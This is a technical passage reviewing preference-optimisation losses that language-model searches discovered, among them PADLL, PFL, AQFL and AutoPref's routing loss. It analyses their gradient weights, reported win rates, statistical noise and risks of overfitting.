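The gradient also flows through V. Near a margin of zero, the logistic loss is lower than the exponential loss, so moving the two pairs apart reduces the total loss. For two pairs close to zero at β = 0.05, the code's formula implies that this effect outweighs the ordinary push on the lower pair when the gap is between about 0.24 and 2.9 nats. At a gap of 1.5 nats, the lower pair has a weight of about −2.8 and the higher pair about +4. DBAQL therefore has its own reversed region, which training probably leaves quickly as the gaps widen. A test on identical pairs would miss this region because V would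 be zero, and a test on a single pair would return an undefined value because one number has no sample variance.

The adaptive quantile loss (AQL) looks similar but hardly depends on the batch, because its "moving quantile" is 0.5 plus a correction of at most 0.005. The loss is mostly logistic at negative margins and mostly hinge at positive ones. Its weight is 0.67 at zero, rises to 0.86 just below x = 1, drops to 0.14 at x = 1, and then falls towards zero at about the same rate as the Savage weight. At large negative margins, the weight stays at 1.

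The adaptive quantile feedback loss (AQFL) computes a threshold from the standard deviation of ρ in the batch and uses more of the logistic loss for pairs further from that threshold. Its gradient weight approaches DPO's in both tails and jumps at the threshold, from about 0.60 to 0.90 at the start of training. At the first step all values of ρ are equal, so the standard deviation has no derivative and the first gradient depends on how the software handles that case.

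### PFL and the missing β

Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the code for five of their seven losses uses ρ in at least one calculation without first multiplying it by β. The code for the policy focused loss (PFL) contains no β, which is equivalent to setting β = 1, twenty times the value used in the search.

PFL also switches between two losses, depending on whether the policy ranks the pair correctly. If it does, the coefficient on ∇ρ is ½σ(−ρ). If it doesn't, the coefficient is 2 until ρ reaches 1 and zero after that. At the start of training, when ρ = 0, a misranked pair therefore has eight times the weight of a correctly ranked one.

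This emphasis corrects few rankings. If the reference model favours the rejected response by more than 1 nat, the pair's own gradient stops at ρ = 1, while the ranking is still wrong. A gap of 1 nat is tiny for responses of hundreds of tokens. Correctly ranked pairs also saturate early. Their sigmoid falls to 0.1 at ρ = 2.2, whereas DPO's sigmoid at β = 0.05 falls to 0.1 only at ρ = 44.

### Do the win rates favour down-weighting?

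The table lists the negative tails alongside the results. The number after each tail class is the weight at a margin of −10 divided by the weight at zero. The AlpacaEval 2 columns show win rates against GPT-4, and the last column shows win rates against human-preferred summaries.

| Loss | Negative tail | AlpacaEval 2 | Length-controlled | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PADLL | constant, 1.0 | 14.07 | 14.89 | 88.5 |
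| AQFL | constant, 1.7 at the start | 13.63 | 15.55 | 85.0 |
| DiscoPOP | constant, reversed at zero | 13.21 | 14.78 | 87.6 |
| DPO, official model | constant, 2.0 | 11.99 | 14.73 | – |
| DPO, own run | constant, 2.0 | 11.23 | 12.81 | 88.3 |
| AQL | constant, 1.5 | 11.11 | 13.63 | 81.9 |
| DBAQL | usually constant, 2.0 | 10.68 | 11.41 | 84.7 |
| Hinge | constant, 1.0 | 10.67 | 13.16 | 83.0 |
| CELL | growing, 15,000 | 10.27 | 12.26 | 86.3 |
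| PFL | constant, 8 for a correctly ranked pair | 8.15 | 10.67 | 79.8 |

The highest and lowest AlpacaEval 2 scores fit the case for down-weighting. PADLL, which halves the weight of negative-margin pairs, scored highest, and the two losses that emphasise bad pairs most scored lowest. The scores in between fit much less well. The hinge loss has the same ratio as PADLL but scored 3.4 points lower, and AQL has a lower ratio than DPO but scored about the same.

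Each win rate in this column has a standard error of about 1 point. PADLL leads the researchers' own DPO run by 2.0 standard errors of the difference, and the official DPO model by 1.4. PADLL is the best of seven discovered losses, and the best of seven equally good losses would beat their average by about 1.35 points by chance. The seven losses average 11.6, as do the two DPO models. CELL is less than one standard error below DPO.

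PFL's deficit is clearer, but its missing β could also explain it. If PFL saturates early, it should improve least on the starting model. It did, winning 68 per cent of comparisons against that model, while DPO won 79 per cent. But early saturation cannot fully explain the deficit, because on summaries PFL won only 44 per cent of comparisons against the starting model.

The summaries also weaken the case for PADLL. It tied with DPO there, and CELL, whose tail grows, did better than AQFL, whose tail is constant. The MT-Bench ranking is different again, with DBAQL first at 7.978. The printed run again shows that these scores are noisy. Immediately after PADLL, GPT-4 proposed the same loss with ρ shifted by 0.2 nats, or 0.01 in the margin, and it scored 0.33 lower, a much larger gap than PADLL's 0.05 lead over DPO on that benchmark.

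The losses also differ less in practice than the extreme ratios in the table suggest, because few pairs are likely to reach a margin of −10 in 100 updates. At a margin of −1, the ratios are 0.7 for PADLL, 1.5 for DPO and 2.3 for CELL. A fairer test would keep PADLL's code, train with factors of 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 2 on negative-margin pairs, use several seeds for each factor, and record how many pairs the factor affects.

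### Objectives evolved on simulated robots

Alfano and colleagues represented each objective with small neural networks and trained 256 agents with slightly different objectives in each round of evolution. The main task was to use 1,280 pairs of recorded movements to teach a simulated four-legged robot to walk without using one leg. They considered only increasing functions, but this does not limit the size of the weight at extreme margins, and some of the building blocks, such as x³ and e^x, allow a weight that grows with the margin.

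Hand-designed losses give the most weight to pairs that the policy misranks. The objective evolved on data with 30 per cent flipped labels instead gave more weight to the contrast between the two movements as the policy's preference for the chosen one increased. On misranked pairs, it kept only a supervised term that raises the probability of the chosen movement.

| Average reward | Clean labels | 30% flipped |
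|---|---|---|
| DPO | 3,528 | 1,519 |
| IPO | 3,618 | 1,133 |
| Supervised term only | 3,287 | 2,049 |
| Evolved on 30% flipped labels | 3,931 | 3,417 |

An agent trained directly on the task earned 3,900. These results support ignoring contradicted pairs when many labels are wrong, although the evolved objective also changed the supervised term and the positive tail.

The growing weights did not transfer to language models, where Alfano and colleagues report that the evolved objectives performed poorly. They suggest that over-optimisation is more likely with text because text data are sparse, whereas the robot data covered most of the relevant situations. Under the overfitting argument, a weight that grows at large positive margins should fail in this way. Alfano and colleagues also note that the robot task had exercised the learned functions only at log-probabilities from −14 to −8, and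 that the functions had an irregular shape outside that range. A grid check over a language model's range of log-probabilities would show such irregularities before training.

The method that did transfer was the paper's hand-designed TA-MPO, which starts with supervised training and gradually switches to a SimPO loss. Its best version beat DPO on AlpacaEval in all three combinations of model and dataset, by 1.5 to 8.8 points. With length control, it lost one comparison by 1.9 points and won the other two by about 1 point. The learning rates and training stages also differed between the methods, so the gains are weak evidence about the shape of the weight.

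### A discovered loss for routing problems

The closest successor to the GPT-4 search is *AutoPref* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026), in which a language model wrote preference losses for training models on planning problems, such as finding the shortest tour of a set of cities. The policy builds many tours of the same cities, and each preference pair consists of a shorter and a longer tour.

Let Δ be the policy's log-probability for the better tour minus that for the worse one, and let d be the difference in length. The discovered loss is a logistic loss of kΔ, clipped to the range from −C to C, where

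k = a(1 − b d/(1 + d))

and a, b and C are constants. Inside the clipping range the weight on Δ is kσ(−kΔ). A larger difference in length makes k smaller, so the weight starts lower and fades more slowly as Δ grows. An earlier hand-designed loss does the opposite and magnifies Δ when the lengths differ more.

Gu and colleagues explain that the smaller k also stops the loss from exploding on badly misordered pairs. The clipping has a stronger effect because, by the formula, it sets a pair's weight to exactly zero beyond the limit, which makes the loss redescending. Few pairs probably reach the limit, since the plotted gradients on sampled training pairs are largest at negative and near-zero margins.

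A second discovered program multiplies each pair's loss by a factor, kept within fixed limits, that increases with both d and the absolute value of Δ. Among misordered pairs, it therefore emphasises the worst ones, the opposite of PADLL's approach. This is reasonable here because a computer measures every tour exactly, so no label is wrong. On tours of 100 cities, the discovered loss alone reduced the average length by 0.0039 and the factor alone by 0.0011. Together they reduced it by 0.0067, which cut the gap to the optimum from 0.17 to 0.09 per cent.

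AutoPref runs several checks on a candidate loss before training. The loss must return finite values and gradients within a time limit, and its behaviour must not change when all tour lengths are rescaled. Swapping the better and worse tours must also reverse the signs of the gradients. As described, the swap test only requires w(x) and w(−x) to have the same sign. A loss that always favoured the worse tour would pass, so the sign of w(0) should also be checked.

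Other work has applied language-model search to related problems. *From AI Assistant to AI Scientist* (2026) reports 63 variants of GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that compares a group of sampled answers to the same question. The best variant raised the overall score on mathematics tests by 4.6 points, to 52.5. It changes how rewards are scaled within a group, so there is no pairwise margin to plot a weight against.

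*Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether algorithms designed by AI agents still work on datasets that the agents never saw. The Elo rating of the standard algorithms rose from 1,129 on the known datasets to 1,144 on the hidden ones, while that of the best agent's algorithms fell from 1,031 to 998. The confidence intervals overlap, but Goldie and colleagues read the pattern as a sign of overfitting to the datasets used for the search. The paper's 14 research areas do not include preference optimisation, but a discovered preference loss carries the same risk, even if its weight passes every check on the grid.
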